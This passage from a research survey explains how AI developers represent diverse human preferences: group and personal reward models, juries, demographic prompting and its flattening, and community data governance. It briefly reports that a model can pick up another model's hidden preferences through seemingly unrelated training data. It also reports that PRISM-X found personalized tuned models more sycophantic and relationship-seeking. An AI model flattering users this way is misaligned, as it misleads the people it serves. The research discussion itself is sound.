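Preferences can also pass from one model to another. *Near-Duplicate Image Selection Transfers Preferences in Vision-Language Models* (2026) summarizes research finding that a model tuned on another model's number sequences can acquire that model's preference for a particular animal.

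A small, informal experiment found no evidence that tuning a model on one country's ratings made it answer survey questions more like people in that country. The experiment used PRISM conversations in which participants were not asked to discuss values or controversial subjects. The experimenters took about 600 comparisons from each of four countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico) and used DPO to tune a separate copy of a very small Qwen model on each country's data. They then compared the four models' answers to international survey questions with the answers of people in each country.

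None of the models reliably matched opinion in its own raters' country better than in the other three countries. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, all four matched American and British opinion at about 0.74 and Chilean and Mexican opinion at about 0.70 to 0.72. The American and British models scored about 0.02 higher on their own raters' country than on the others, while the Chilean and Mexican models scored 0.02 to 0.03 lower on theirs. But four identical models would have produced almost the same figures, because each would have been closer to American and British opinion regardless of who rated the training answers.

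The experimenters also looked for differences in writing style between the American and British models. Only three of 22 features, such as the number of colons and question marks, differed reliably, and all three differed only slightly. Chance alone would produce about one reliable difference among 22 features. A classifier that used all 22 features to guess which model had written a text was right 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss.

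The test could easily have missed a weak effect. It used six hundred comparisons, far fewer than a commercial dataset such as Meta's for Llama 2, and the opinions in the output of a model with half a billion parameters may be too unstable for ratings to shift.

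## Separate rewards for groups, value types and individuals

Changing the annotators still leaves everyone with one reward. A developer who records who made each choice can learn several rewards instead, dividing people more or less finely:

| Level | Records needed besides the choices | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic groups | Each annotator's category | One reward per group, often combined in a single language model |
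| Chosen panels | Each annotator's ID and categories | Predicted verdicts of any panel the developer specifies |
| Value types | Each annotator's ID | A few rewards, and a type for each person |
| Individuals | Each user's ID and some of their own choices | Different answers for different users |

Dividing annotators more finely means that each reward averages over fewer people. Suppose two equally large groups pick the blunt answer 60 and 40 percent of the time, and each person always makes the same choice. A pooled reward can predict only 50 percent of the choices, group rewards can predict 60 percent, and individual rewards could in principle predict all of them. But finer divisions leave each reward with less data to learn from, and predicting people's choices better doesn't guarantee that they will like the tuned model's answers better.

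### One reward per group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, trained a reward model for each group and then tuned a single language model for everybody, with the aim of making the worst-off group as well off as possible. The quantity to maximize is

(lowest average reward of any group) − β × (average of log(tuned probability ÷ starting probability))

where the second term is the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. In each round of training, the algorithm finds the group whose average reward is currently lowest and adjusts the language model to raise it.

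Suppose the reward models of two groups score three answers about the rent increase like this:

| Answer | Group 1 (80% of people) | Group 2 (20%) | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 10 | 2 | 8.4 | 2 |
| Cautious | 3 | 9 | 4.2 | 3 |
| Blunt, with one warning | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | 7 |

Maximizing the average favours the blunt answer. The max-min rule favours the third answer, which gives group 1 three fewer points and group 2 five more.

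The rule compares scores between groups, but Bradley-Terry training only determines score differences within a group. Adding 10 to all of group 2's scores would leave its predicted choices unchanged. Group 1 would then have the lowest score for every answer, however, and the rule would pick the blunt answer. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, acknowledge this ambiguity and remove it by restricting the form of the reward. That makes the comparison mathematically well defined, but a score of 7 may still not mean the same amount of satisfaction in both groups.

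Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users with different tastes. When the groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted 67 percent of one group's choices and 70 percent of the other's. When one group was ten times larger, the model predicted 72 percent of the majority's choices but only 42 percent of the minority's, which is worse than the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

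They then compared tuned models with the original one on 50 prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge. In three pairs of groups, the max-min model won 56 to 60 percent of the time by the smaller group's standards, while a model tuned on a single reward from the ten-to-one data won only 45 or 46 percent. However, the max-min model appears to have learned from groups of equal size. Its advantage over a model tuned on a single reward from balanced data was only 2 to 8 points for the same groups, and a win rate measured on 50 prompts is typically off by about 7 points.

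Mukherjee and colleagues focus on what happens when the worst-off group is also a small minority. Its reward model then has few comparisons to learn from, so the algorithm may work hard to maximize a reward that the group doesn't actually have. Their solution is to learn a set of features from everyone's choices and give each group its own weights:

r_g(answer) = w_g1 × feature 1 + w_g2 × feature 2 + ...

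If a large group and a small group agree on which answers are polite but value politeness differently, the model can learn to recognize politeness from the large group's data. It then needs the small group's data only to learn how much that group values politeness.

They tested this on film reviews and school mathematics. For film reviews, the majority wanted short reviews and the minority mostly wanted positive ones. For mathematics, the majority mostly wanted short responses and the minority mostly wanted the model to ask guiding questions. The table shows the minority's average score. A model tuned on the true rewards scored 0.81 on film reviews and 0.41 on mathematics.

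| Minority's share of the data | Films, MaxMin | Films, SharedRep | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Sharing features clearly helped the smallest minorities, but in mathematics the older method did better once the minority reached 15 percent. MaxMin's mathematics score fell from 0.24 to 0.14 when the minority's share rose from 1 to 5 percent, which is hard to explain except by differences between training runs. The reported errors of 0.002 to 0.004 evidently don't include those differences, so the older method's small leads at 15 and 20 percent may not mean much.

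Mukherjee and colleagues also derive an error bound that shrinks with the size of the whole dataset, however small the group. The bound is probably too optimistic for tiny groups, because a group's weights can only be learned from its own comparisons. In both tasks, the researchers computed all the preferences from measures such as length and positivity instead of collecting them from people, and they told the algorithm which group each comparison came from.

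With real people, a more basic problem is that a group's reward is itself a pooled average over the group's members. In the example with five annotators, two of the three under 55 chose the blunt answer to the second pair. A reward for that age group would therefore score the blunt answer 0.69 higher than the cautious one, although annotator 3 preferred the cautious one. The max-min rule raises the average for the worst-off group, but someone in that group with unusual tastes may gain nothing from it.

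### Juries chosen by the developer

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) develops a method for classifying toxic comments that predicts individual annotators' ratings first and groups them afterwards. A developer specifies who should fill a jury's twelve seats, for example six women and six men, or four Black conservatives among the twelve. The system randomly draws annotators who fit the description, predicts how each would rate a comment from 0 to 4, and averages the predictions. It repeats the draw many times and reports the median of these averages, so the result doesn't depend much on which twelve people are in any one jury.

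The prediction model combines a language model, which represents the comment, with the kind of network that recommends films. It learns something about each annotator and something about each demographic group, so a person with few labels can borrow from similar people. Gordon and colleagues trained it on a dataset of 107,620 comments with five ratings each. On new comments, these were the average errors in predicting one person's rating:

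| What the model knew | Average error |
|---|---|
| Only the comment | 0.90 |
| The comment and the annotator's groups | 0.81 |
| The comment, the groups and who the annotator was | 0.61 |

Knowing the individual annotator reduced the error by a further 0.20, more than twice the reduction from knowing only their groups. The error fell most for the groups whose labels the ordinary classifier predicted worst, from 1.12 to 0.65 for Black annotators and from 0.83 to 0.62 for Asian annotators. These annotators had labelled other comments in the training data, so the method can't achieve the same reduction for someone who isn't in that data.

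Gordon and colleagues also asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries, and could analyse 16 of the designs. On average, the juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White people in the original dataset and 31.5 times the share of non-binary people. Using these juries changed 14 percent of classifications, so composition affects the verdicts, but nobody tested whether members of the moderators' communities preferred the new ones. Like weighting, raising a group's share 31-fold also relies heavily on the few people in that group who labelled comments.

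A developer could use a jury's average predicted rating as a reward for tuning a language model. Choosing the jury would still be political, but its makeup would be a setting that others can inspect rather than an accident of recruitment. The jury can also vary with the subject. Gordon and colleagues suggest giving women more seats when a comment concerns women, and their system can find the smallest change in a jury that would reverse its verdict.

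### Types inferred from choices

People can also be grouped by how they choose, without any demographic information. Chakraborty and colleagues do this with a procedure called expectation-maximization:

1. Start with two or more reward models that differ somewhat.
2. Assign each annotator to the reward model that makes all of their choices together most probable.
3. Retrain each reward model on the choices of the people assigned to it.
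4. Repeat until the assignments stop changing.

Suppose one reward model gives a person's three choices probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8, and another gives them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3. The products are 0.34 and 0.06, so the procedure assigns the person to the first type. When GPT-4 simulated annotators from two groups, the procedure had sorted all of them correctly after four rounds. Real people are unlikely to divide so clearly into two types. The developer also has to choose the number of types, and a type may consist of people who like long answers rather than people who share a moral outlook.

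*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) describes differences between people in words, which makes them easier to inspect. A language model reads some of a person's past ratings and writes a short profile of the values that might explain them, such as a "strong belief in individual liberty and autonomy". A second model reads the profile and predicts how the person will rate something new. The researchers trained only the second model, partly to keep the profiles understandable.

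They compared profiles with other descriptions of a person by measuring

usable information = average prediction loss without the description − average loss with it

If a description raises the predicted probability of the person's actual answer from 0.5 to 0.6, the gain is 0.69 − 0.51, or 0.18. The test raters were not in the training data, but the model received a profile or examples drawn from some of their ratings.

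Across four large datasets, the raw examples contained the most information, and the profiles kept more than 70 percent of it. Demographics added little, except in a survey of American political opinion, where they were more informative than the profiles, as one would expect given that they included political affiliation. Using profiles and demographics together usually worked best.

These results are encouraging, but they don't all concern people judging chatbots. In one of the four datasets, the "raters" were abstract values, rights and duties rather than people. PRISM, the most relevant dataset, had about 8,000 comparisons in this experiment, too few for firm conclusions. Sorensen and colleagues did find contrasting types in it, such as people who like simple answers and people who like nuanced, comprehensive ones.

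The researchers also sorted raters into a few types, each with one shared profile. For the chatbot safety ratings in DICES, two types preserved 60 percent of the usable information, and eight preserved about as much as a separate profile for each rater. These types were spread almost evenly across demographic groups. In the political survey, one type consisted almost entirely of self-described conservatives and another mostly of liberals, although the profile writer had no demographic data. On hate speech, a few types preserved much less of the information.

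The two DICES types differed mainly in how readily people called something toxic. Knowing someone's type therefore helps a great deal in predicting how they rate the safety of a single item, but probably less in predicting which of two responses they prefer. A developer can't assume that a few types will explain chatbot preferences as well as they explain safety ratings.

### A reward for each person

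In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) objects to pooling because it serves an average user who may not exist. A pooled model will disappoint someone on formality, detail and style if that person is in the minority on all three. A simple calculation supports her. If 60 percent of people prefer the more popular option on each of three independent questions, only 22 percent (0.6³) prefer it on all three, and with five questions the figure falls to 8 percent.

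Personalized reward models usually have the same structure as SharedRep-RLHF, with a set of weights for each person instead of each group. Learning a few weights takes much less data than training a whole reward model. But the shared features must include whatever matters to the person, and the model can learn a feature from annotators only if some of them care about it.

Kang (2026) proves in *Personalized Alignment Revisited* that a simple learning method can keep its total loss from poor answers below a fixed limit, however long it runs, if users' weights together cover all the features that could change somebody's best answer. If they don't, the total loss of any method in a broad class grows at least logarithmically with the number of interactions. The proof assumes that the set of users is fixed and that each person's best answer beats the next best by a clear margin. The second assumption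 is often false when a chatbot has two decent replies to choose from. Still, the result suggests that diverse recruitment remains important even when everyone gets their own reward.

### Better predictions and better answers

On PRISM, personalization has so far brought little extra accuracy. *PEBS* (2026) describes a pooled reward model that predicted 64.0 percent of the choices of 278 people whose data it had not seen. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a personalized reward model that also draws on types of similar users. It reached 65.3 percent, and 65.2 percent when every type counted equally, so it predicted the choices of rare types about as well as those of common ones. The two papers prepared the data differently, so the 1.3-point gap is only a rough estimate of what personalization adds.

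People's inconsistency may be part of the reason, but it can't explain every disappointing result. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a test on which near-perfect accuracy is possible, the best model scored below 76 percent in every domain. Larger models did not always do better. A reward model with 7 billion parameters scored 66 to 75 percent, while a 20-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 63 to 67 percent.

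A personalized reward can affect what people receive without further tuning, by picking the best of many candidate answers. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026), a personalized ranker chose among 64 candidates and beat four general reward models on all nine datasets. Its lead over the best of them was 0.010 to 0.048 on a 0-to-1 measure of word overlap with a reference text, which is a poor substitute for asking users. Kang describes the evidence for personalized methods as mixed, citing Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025). Their paper, *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, found that methods without personalization often do as well or better, both at predicting preferences and in the quality of the resulting answers.

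The most direct test brought back people whose own preferences had gone into the models. Two years after PRISM, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, recruited 530 of its participants from 52 countries. Each participant talked to four models side by side without knowing which was which:

- Llama 3.1 8B, as Meta had released it.
- The same model after DPO on everyone's PRISM preferences.
- The same model after a personalized form of DPO.
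- A Llama model without further tuning, whose prompt described the participant's demographics, in some cases with a summary of their PRISM preferences.

The personalized model learned ten "soft tokens" for each person. These are strings of numbers that the model reads before the prompt, as if they were words. Each person's tokens are a weighted mixture of components that everyone shares. Training minimized

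α × (DPO loss with the person's tokens) + (1 − α) × (DPO loss with a generic user's tokens)

so the model also learned a default for people it knows nothing about.

| Model | Favourite after one reply | Rating after the conversation, compared with the released model |
|---|---|---|
| Individual tuning | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled tuning | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Released model | 22.0% | – |
| Personal information in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

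On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated individual tuning about 1.5 points higher than pooled tuning, a statistically significant but very small difference. When they ranked the models after the conversation, the two did not differ significantly in how often they came first. Participants clearly preferred models tuned on PRISM, but most of the benefit came from tuning on pooled preferences, which included their own.

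Length explains much of this. The tuned models' first replies averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the released model, and every additional 100 characters multiplied a reply's odds of being chosen by 1.57. By that estimate, 49 extra characters would raise the odds by about 25 percent, while pooled tuning raised them by 31 percent and individual tuning by 46 percent. Individual tuning kept a significant advantage over the released model after the researchers adjusted for length, so it probably captured something about people's preferences besides a liking for longer answers.

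Kirk and colleagues suggest that people's preferences may overlap a lot, or that a pooled model may already adapt to users because their questions reveal something about them. The candidate answers may matter too, since training on PRISM's answers hardly moved a model towards traditional values in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. If the answers rarely differed in values, individual tuning could mostly learn personal tastes in style. A test with more varied answers might find a larger benefit.

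Critics object that pooled models are good enough, and Gârbacea replies that satisfied users don't know how much better a personalized model could be. PRISM-X participants could compare the two directly, and the average difference was small. An average can hide larger gains for people with unusual tastes, and the experiment used a small model with little data about each person.

### Few choices per person

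The PRISM data used in *PEBS* contain about 19 comparisons per participant. If someone picks the blunter answer 70 percent of the time, an estimate of that rate from 19 relevant comparisons would typically be off by about 11 percentage points. Most of the 19 won't involve bluntness, and the reward model has to learn the person's other tastes too. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), which trains a reward model to adapt quickly to new users, keeps 1,287 PRISM participants with an average of six conversations each. In its other test, on summaries of Reddit posts, each new user supplied 50 comparisons, which is probably more than most chatbot users would tolerate.

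Gârbacea replies that learning from a few examples, asking well-chosen questions and sharing parameters between users can greatly reduce the data needed. She also notes that one processor can serve thousands of small personal add-ons to a model, so computing costs need not be prohibitive. But Zhang, Lin and colleagues say personalized reward models still perform poorly for new users who have given little feedback. Community Alignment would allow a better test than PRISM because each of its annotators typically made many more comparisons.

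A user's reward model could start from the preferences of their communities until the user has supplied enough choices. *CommunityBench* (2026) treats a person as belonging to several communities at once. A model trained on community preferences simulated individuals' responses more accurately than one given only their demographics in its prompt.

PRISM-X offers some evidence against another objection, that preferences are too unstable to be worth learning. When participants were shown what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92 percent agreed that it still reflected their preferences, although 47 percent edited the text when given the chance. General wishes may be more stable than ratings of particular answers. Gârbacea recommends treating lasting tastes, such as a preference for formality, separately from temporary needs, such as a quick answer in an emergency.

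### Privacy and flattery

A reward that captures one person's preferences in detail also records personal information. Gârbacea warns that a system could infer someone's politics, health or sexual orientation from seemingly harmless preferences. She proposes collecting less data, keeping it on users' own devices where possible, and letting people see, correct and delete what the system has learned. Sorensen and colleagues suggest letting people write or edit their own value profiles, or assigning them to a broad type instead of profiling them individually. A profile in plain English is easier for its subject to correct than a list of numbers, but also easier for others to read.

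People seem to care how a system learns about them. PRISM-X participants gave methods based on explicit feedback, such as ratings and stated preferences, an acceptability score of 74 out of 100. Methods that infer preferences from demographics, chat history or psychological traits averaged 53.

Personalization could also lead models to flatter people's existing views. In PRISM-X, an AI judge scored the tuned models 0.50 points higher on a ten-point scale of sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement and praise, and 0.63 points higher on seeking a relationship with the user. The models also became more specific. Participants gave higher ratings for all three traits, especially specificity. Multiplying the increase in each trait by its association with ratings gives about 2.2 rating points for specificity, 1.1 for sycophancy and 0.7 for relationship-seeking, although these associations may not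 be causal.

These scores combine pooled and individual tuning, so they don't show that personalization makes flattery worse. They do show that pooling doesn't protect against it, since people with very different opinions may all enjoy agreement. Personalization also lets a model agree with each of them about different things. Gârbacea proposes requiring some diversity of viewpoints even when it lowers immediate satisfaction. She also notes that many people don't want to be trapped in a bubble, and that a system could learn this preference too. PRISM-X measured satisfaction during a 52-minute session, so it doesn't show whether people would still like a flattering model after a year.

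### Defaults and rules for everyone

Even a highly personalized system needs common standards, and Gârbacea proposes three levels:

| Level | Examples |
|---|---|
| Personalize freely | Tone, length, format, technical depth |
| Personalize with safeguards | Value-laden topics, sensitive content, vulnerable users |
| Keep the same for everyone | Factual accuracy, safety-critical information, harm to third parties |

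This answers the complaint that personalization would make models impossible to hold to account, at least for cases that clearly belong on one level. Other cases are harder to place. One of the DICES types had a "high tolerance for offensive language". A developer could reasonably treat that as a matter of taste when the user asks for a rude joke, but it is much less clear what to do when the joke is about a third person. Similarly, giving fewer warnings is a matter of style in an answer about cake, but it also affects safety in an answer about combining medicines.

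Developers still need a source for the common rules and for the default for a new user. Some answers also have many readers. A chatbot that drafts a notice for all the tenants in a building can't adapt it to one person's reward, so it needs a way to weigh the readers' preferences, such as pooling, a max-min rule or a chosen jury.

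## Language models standing in for demographic groups

A jury or a max-min rule needs judgments from every group it is supposed to represent, and recruiting people is slow and expensive. Demographic prompting is a much cheaper substitute, and it takes four steps:

1. The developer picks a category or a combination, such as "a Black woman aged 60".
2. The category goes into the prompt with the text to judge. The template in Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, asks how a person with the listed attributes would rate the text.
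3. The model gives each possible answer a probability. The developer takes the likeliest answer, draws one at random or keeps all the probabilities.
4. The result becomes a training label, or a check on labels from other people.

Human annotators make judgments for their own reasons, and their demographic category is simply recorded alongside. A language model standing in for an annotator is given only the category, so two simulated Black women aged 60 differ only by chance. Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) write in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* that simulated populations already replace human respondents in some alignment work. How far this extends to commercial reward models is not publicly known.

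### Whom the prompt helps

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested 23 open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Its data contained 43,402 ratings by 971 people, who judged on a five-point scale how intimate a tweet was, how offensive a Reddit comment was or how polite a work email was. Each model rated the texts without a profile and then with profiles of one or two attributes. The researchers compared each model's probabilities for the five answers with the matching group's ratings, using the same measure as Elle's audit of reward models, where 1 is a perfect match.

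Without a profile, the models generally matched White and college-educated annotators best. Adding a profile improved the match for 10 of 11 base models, which have only learned to predict text. Among the 12 instruction-tuned models, the kind people use as chatbots, adding a profile helped five, hurt five and made no difference to two.

In the instruction-tuned models, profiles slightly improved the match with the real ratings of White people and men, but worsened it for Black people, Asian people and women. The match fell most on offensiveness, by 0.074 for Black annotators and 0.087 for Black women. A fall of 0.087 is equivalent to moving about 35 percent of the probability one step further from the group's real ratings.

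The table shows average offensiveness ratings, with the five-point scale converted to run from 0 to 1.

| Group | How far its real ratings differ from the overall average | How far naming the group shifts instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |

Women rated the comments almost exactly as annotators did overall, but the models gave higher ratings when told to answer as a woman. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the demographic profile in the prompt triggers a stereotype of who takes offence. When told to answer as a Black annotator, the models correctly raised their ratings, but by about 50 percent too much. Overshooting can't be the whole problem, because a model that started at the overall average would still have moved closer to Black annotators'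 average. Presumably the models started too high or raised their ratings of the wrong comments.

Even when a demographic profile brings a model's ratings closer to a group's, this is weak evidence that the model has captured the group's perspective. On politeness, the models' average rating without a profile was 0.38, compared with 0.58 for people, so almost anything that raised the models' ratings brought them closer to people's. Only 5 of 11 profiles moved the ratings in the direction that the group actually differed.

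One weakness of the study is that each text had only about six ratings, so a minority group's "distribution" for a text was often one person's answer. When a model is scored against a single answer, the measure on average favours putting all the probability on the group's middle answer over reproducing the group's range of answers. The main group comparisons held up in two checks for distortions of this kind. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in American survey data. Profiles barely changed most answers, but they disproportionately distorted answers to a few questions and answers for some underrepresented groups.

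### Adding more attributes

If describing a person only as "a woman" is too vague, a natural remedy is to add her age, race, education and politics. Kamruzzaman and colleagues tried every combination of the attributes in each of five datasets, which had five to nine attributes apiece, on five open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. They measured agreement with human labels mainly by Cohen's kappa, which has the same scale as alpha.

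The full set of attributes was never the best choice. On toxicity, Mistral's kappa rose from 0.276 with no attributes to 0.323 with LGBTQ status and political affiliation. On politeness, adding race alone lowered Llama's kappa from 0.349 to 0.252. The researchers report that no combination beat a prompt without demographics in 12 of the 25 pairings of model and task, and that in a couple of others the best combination had four or five attributes. Their conclusion that agreement peaks with one to three attributes is therefore too simple.

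The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the full set. Eight attributes make 56 possible sets of three but only one full set, so the sets of three had 56 chances to include a high score by luck. But luck would favour sets of four even more, since there are 70 of them, and they rarely scored best.

It is also hard to know in advance which attributes to include. The attributes that best predicted differences among human annotators did not reliably help the models, and none of the 25 correlations was statistically significant.

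Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that, in one 72-billion-parameter model, describing simulated people in more detail made the model's internal representations of them more alike. They first described the people by age and gender, then added education, decision style and background. As the descriptions became richer, the average distance between the representations fell from 14.38 to 5.90.

### Readable, faithful and used

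A model might simulate groups badly because it knows little about them, or because it doesn't use what it knows. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, tried to separate these explanations in Mistral-7B, using the real answers of 169 groups in surveys by the Pew Research Center. Each group combined two attributes, such as Democrats aged 18 to 29. He distinguishes three properties:

- Identity is readable if a simple statistical model can predict a group's answers from the language model's internal activity. Earlier research had shown this.
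- It is faithful if groups with similar opinions also have similar internal representations.
- It is used if changing the identity in the prompt changes the answers accordingly.

Robbani tested faithfulness by measuring how far apart each pair of groups was in their real answers and in their representations, then correlating the two sets of distances. At the best locations in the model, the correlation reached about 0.6 for combinations of age and party, after correcting for having searched more than 1,000 locations. For race and religion it was only 0.2 to 0.3.

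The model hardly used the demographic identity in its prompt. Replacing the whole identity moved its predicted answers by about 0.004, while their average distance from the real answers was about 0.37. On one question, the real gap between two age groups was 11 percentage points and the simulated gap was 1.7.

Reading the model's internal activity worked better than asking the model, reducing the error from 0.300 to 0.211 for groups defined by age and party. But ignoring the group and predicting the average of other groups' real answers gave an error of 0.133. *Population Fidelity* (2026) similarly found that a baseline that ignored demographics matched or beat other models in 157 of 164 tests. These baselines have an advantage because they use real answers to the question, which a developer with no human data wouldn't have. Still, they show that a simulation can look accurate while containing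 almost no information about how groups differ.

Robbani ran his most direct causal tests only on Mistral-7B, a small, old model. Newer models may do better, but *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) found that Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT 5.6 Luna did not always beat simple methods based on how similar survey questions are in meaning.

### Flattening

A simulated group also tends to give its most common answer far more often than its real members do, which researchers call flattening. Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, measured flattening with the 2020 American National Election Studies, a large survey of US citizens. They used two of its multiple-choice questions, on when abortion should be legal and what to do about unauthorized immigrants. They described 395 combinations of sex, race, education and religion to GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 3.1, and recorded the probability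 of each answer.

They called a group homogeneous if its most common answer had more than 95 percent of the total:

| | Abortion | Immigration |
|---|---|---|
| Real respondents | 40% of groups | 30% of groups |
| GPT-4 | 80% | nearly 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 80% | nearly 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 40% | nearly 100% |

The real groups were probably less united than this suggests. The survey had about 6,500 respondents, or 16 per group on average, so many groups must have had only one or two members, and a group of one is always unanimous. The true gap between people and models is therefore probably larger.

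The models' overall results also changed with the number of attributes in each profile, whereas dividing real survey respondents into finer groups can't change the total. When GPT-4 received no profile or only a few attributes, its dominant answer was that abortion should always be a woman's choice, which about half of real respondents chose. With all four attributes, the dominant answer across the whole simulated population became that the law should allow abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the woman's life.

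Li, Li and Qiu suggest that flattening pays when a model is trained to match people's answers. If a share p of a group holds the majority view and the model gives that view with probability q, the chance of matching a random member is

q × p + (1 − q) × (1 − p)

Later tuning is more likely than the first stage of training to narrow a model's answers. On a scale where 1 means equal probability for all five answers, Occhipinti and colleagues measured an average spread of 0.92 in base models and 0.27 in instruction-tuned ones. The first stage uses a logarithmic loss, which is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the real shares. Rewarding matches with individual answers would instead favor a model that always gives the majority answer. For a group split 60/40, such a model matches 60 percent of the time, while one that also answers 60/40 matches 52 percent of the time.

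An example shows what flattening does to preference data. Suppose 60 percent of annotators under 55 prefer the blunt answer about the rent increase, and 40 percent of those aged 55 and over do. A simulation gets both majorities right but gives each one 98 percent of the choices:

| | Real annotators | Simulated annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Under 55, prefer the blunt answer | 60% | 98% |
| 55 and over, prefer the blunt answer | 40% | 2% |
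| Two people under 55 disagree | 48% | 4% |
| Share of all variation that lies between the age groups (equal sizes) | 4% | 92% |
| Score gap learned from the younger group | 0.41 | 3.89 |

This simulation gets the majority answers right, but it leaves out almost all of the 40 percent of younger people who prefer caution. As a result, age appears to determine taste. A researcher who used simulated annotators to find out whether demographic categories matter would get nearly the opposite of the right answer.

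Some flattening comes from how researchers question the model. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) found that a model came closer to the real distribution of a group's answers when asked for the whole distribution (a distance of 0.011 to 0.023) than when it gave one answer at a time (0.056 to 0.090).

### Estimating a group's average

The best case for simulation comes from *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026), which asked models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find a comment toxic. For each of 120 comments, the study compared the models' estimates with at least 50 direct ratings from the relevant group. For women's judgments, one model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own ratings. The models also estimated the percentage more accurately than individual people did, including members of the group.

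This is useful because many datasets have only three to five labels per item, but the standard is low. If a group splits 60/40 on a comment, the average of four yes-or-no labels is typically off by about 24 percentage points.

The estimates were also least accurate for the groups that are hardest to recruit. On the DICES safety data, error grew as groups became more specific and was generally higher for smaller racial groups. People did better than most models at predicting how men's and non-binary people's reactions to particular comments differed. Amin and colleagues tried to estimate only the average, so even a perfect estimate of 60 percent would not identify the people in the other 40 percent.

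### Finding items that divide people

A developer with a limited budget could use models to decide which items should get more human judgments. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that different models disagreed with one another much more on texts that had divided human coders. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), disagreement among models from different companies also identified items that were hard to label. Asking a model to imitate individual experts produced little variation, so consulting several models seems better than giving one model several identities.

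These annotators were applying a codebook, so much of their disagreement was about unclear texts or rules. Differences of taste may be harder to detect. In Zhang, Wang and colleagues' study of chatbot answers, an AI judge was about as decisive on pairs that annotators disagreed about as on pairs they agreed about, although this was a single judge rather than a panel. A model's confidence isn't a reliable guide either. Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Ghost Annotator*, found that when models chose a label that no human annotator had given, larger models were more confident in that label than smaller ones.

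### Fine-tuning on survey answers

Developers can also train a model to reproduce a group's spread of opinion. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, tuned four open models on 3,229 Pew questions, with the answers of 22 American groups. For each question and group, they minimized

sum over answers of (real share) × log(real share ÷ predicted probability)

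This loss penalizes flattening directly. For a group split 60/40, the loss is 0.90 for a prediction of 98/2 and zero for a prediction of 60/40.

On questions that weren't in the training data, tuning reduced the largest model's average distance from the real answers from 0.138 to 0.094. Guessing that all answers are equally common gave 0.178, and resampling the real respondents gave 0.031, which is roughly the best achievable. Tuning also improved predictions for age groups missing from the training data. The tuned model's predictions varied with the education level in the prompt much as real opinion does, which they had not done before tuning.

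On questions from a different organization's survey, Suh and colleagues report reductions of 39 to 42 percent compared with the best alternative. These results look better than Robbani's account, which describes this kind of tuning as transferring poorly to other surveys.

They recommend using the method in pilot studies to try out questions, test the analysis and decide which groups to recruit in larger numbers. Mistakes there matter less because real people still answer the final survey. The experiment doesn't support using the predictions as preference data, because the tuned model's error was still about three times the minimum and a group's opinions on guns or immigration are weak evidence of which chatbot answer its members would choose.

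### Simulated labels as training data

There is less evidence on whether models can simulate preference judgments, and it is less encouraging. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) gave models examples of individual evaluators' past judgments, far more information than a demographic label provides, and had them predict how each person would compare new pairs of answers. The predictions were not significantly better than always guessing that person's most frequent verdict.

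Simulated labels may be safer when combined with human ones. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) treats simulated labels as a cheap but possibly biased proxy when estimating each group's average. In the simplest version, a researcher measures the model's error on a small sample and subtracts it. Suppose a model predicts that a group would find 70 percent of 10,000 answers too blunt. On 200 of those answers, the model predicts 72 percent but real members of the group say 60 percent. Subtracting this 12-point error gives a corrected estimate of 58 percent. The method corrects the group's average but not the individual labels, which would still be wrong if they were used to train a reward model. It also requires real annotators from every group, including the small ones that developers most want to simulate.

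## Data collection governed by the communities concerned

Annotators from a small group can have very little say over how their data is collected and used. A company could hire 500 Muslim annotators but write all the prompts itself, decide who counts as Muslim, merge the answers by majority vote and keep the data. The annotators would influence the model only by answering the company's questions.

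How much control a community has depends on who holds five decision rights:

- **Questions:** who chooses the prompts, the answers on offer and what to ask about them.
- **Membership:** who decides which people belong to the community and may take part.
- **Aggregation:** who sets the rule for merging judgments when people disagree.
- **Ownership:** who owns the data or sets the terms of its licence.
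- **Withdrawal:** who can take the data back or stop its further use.

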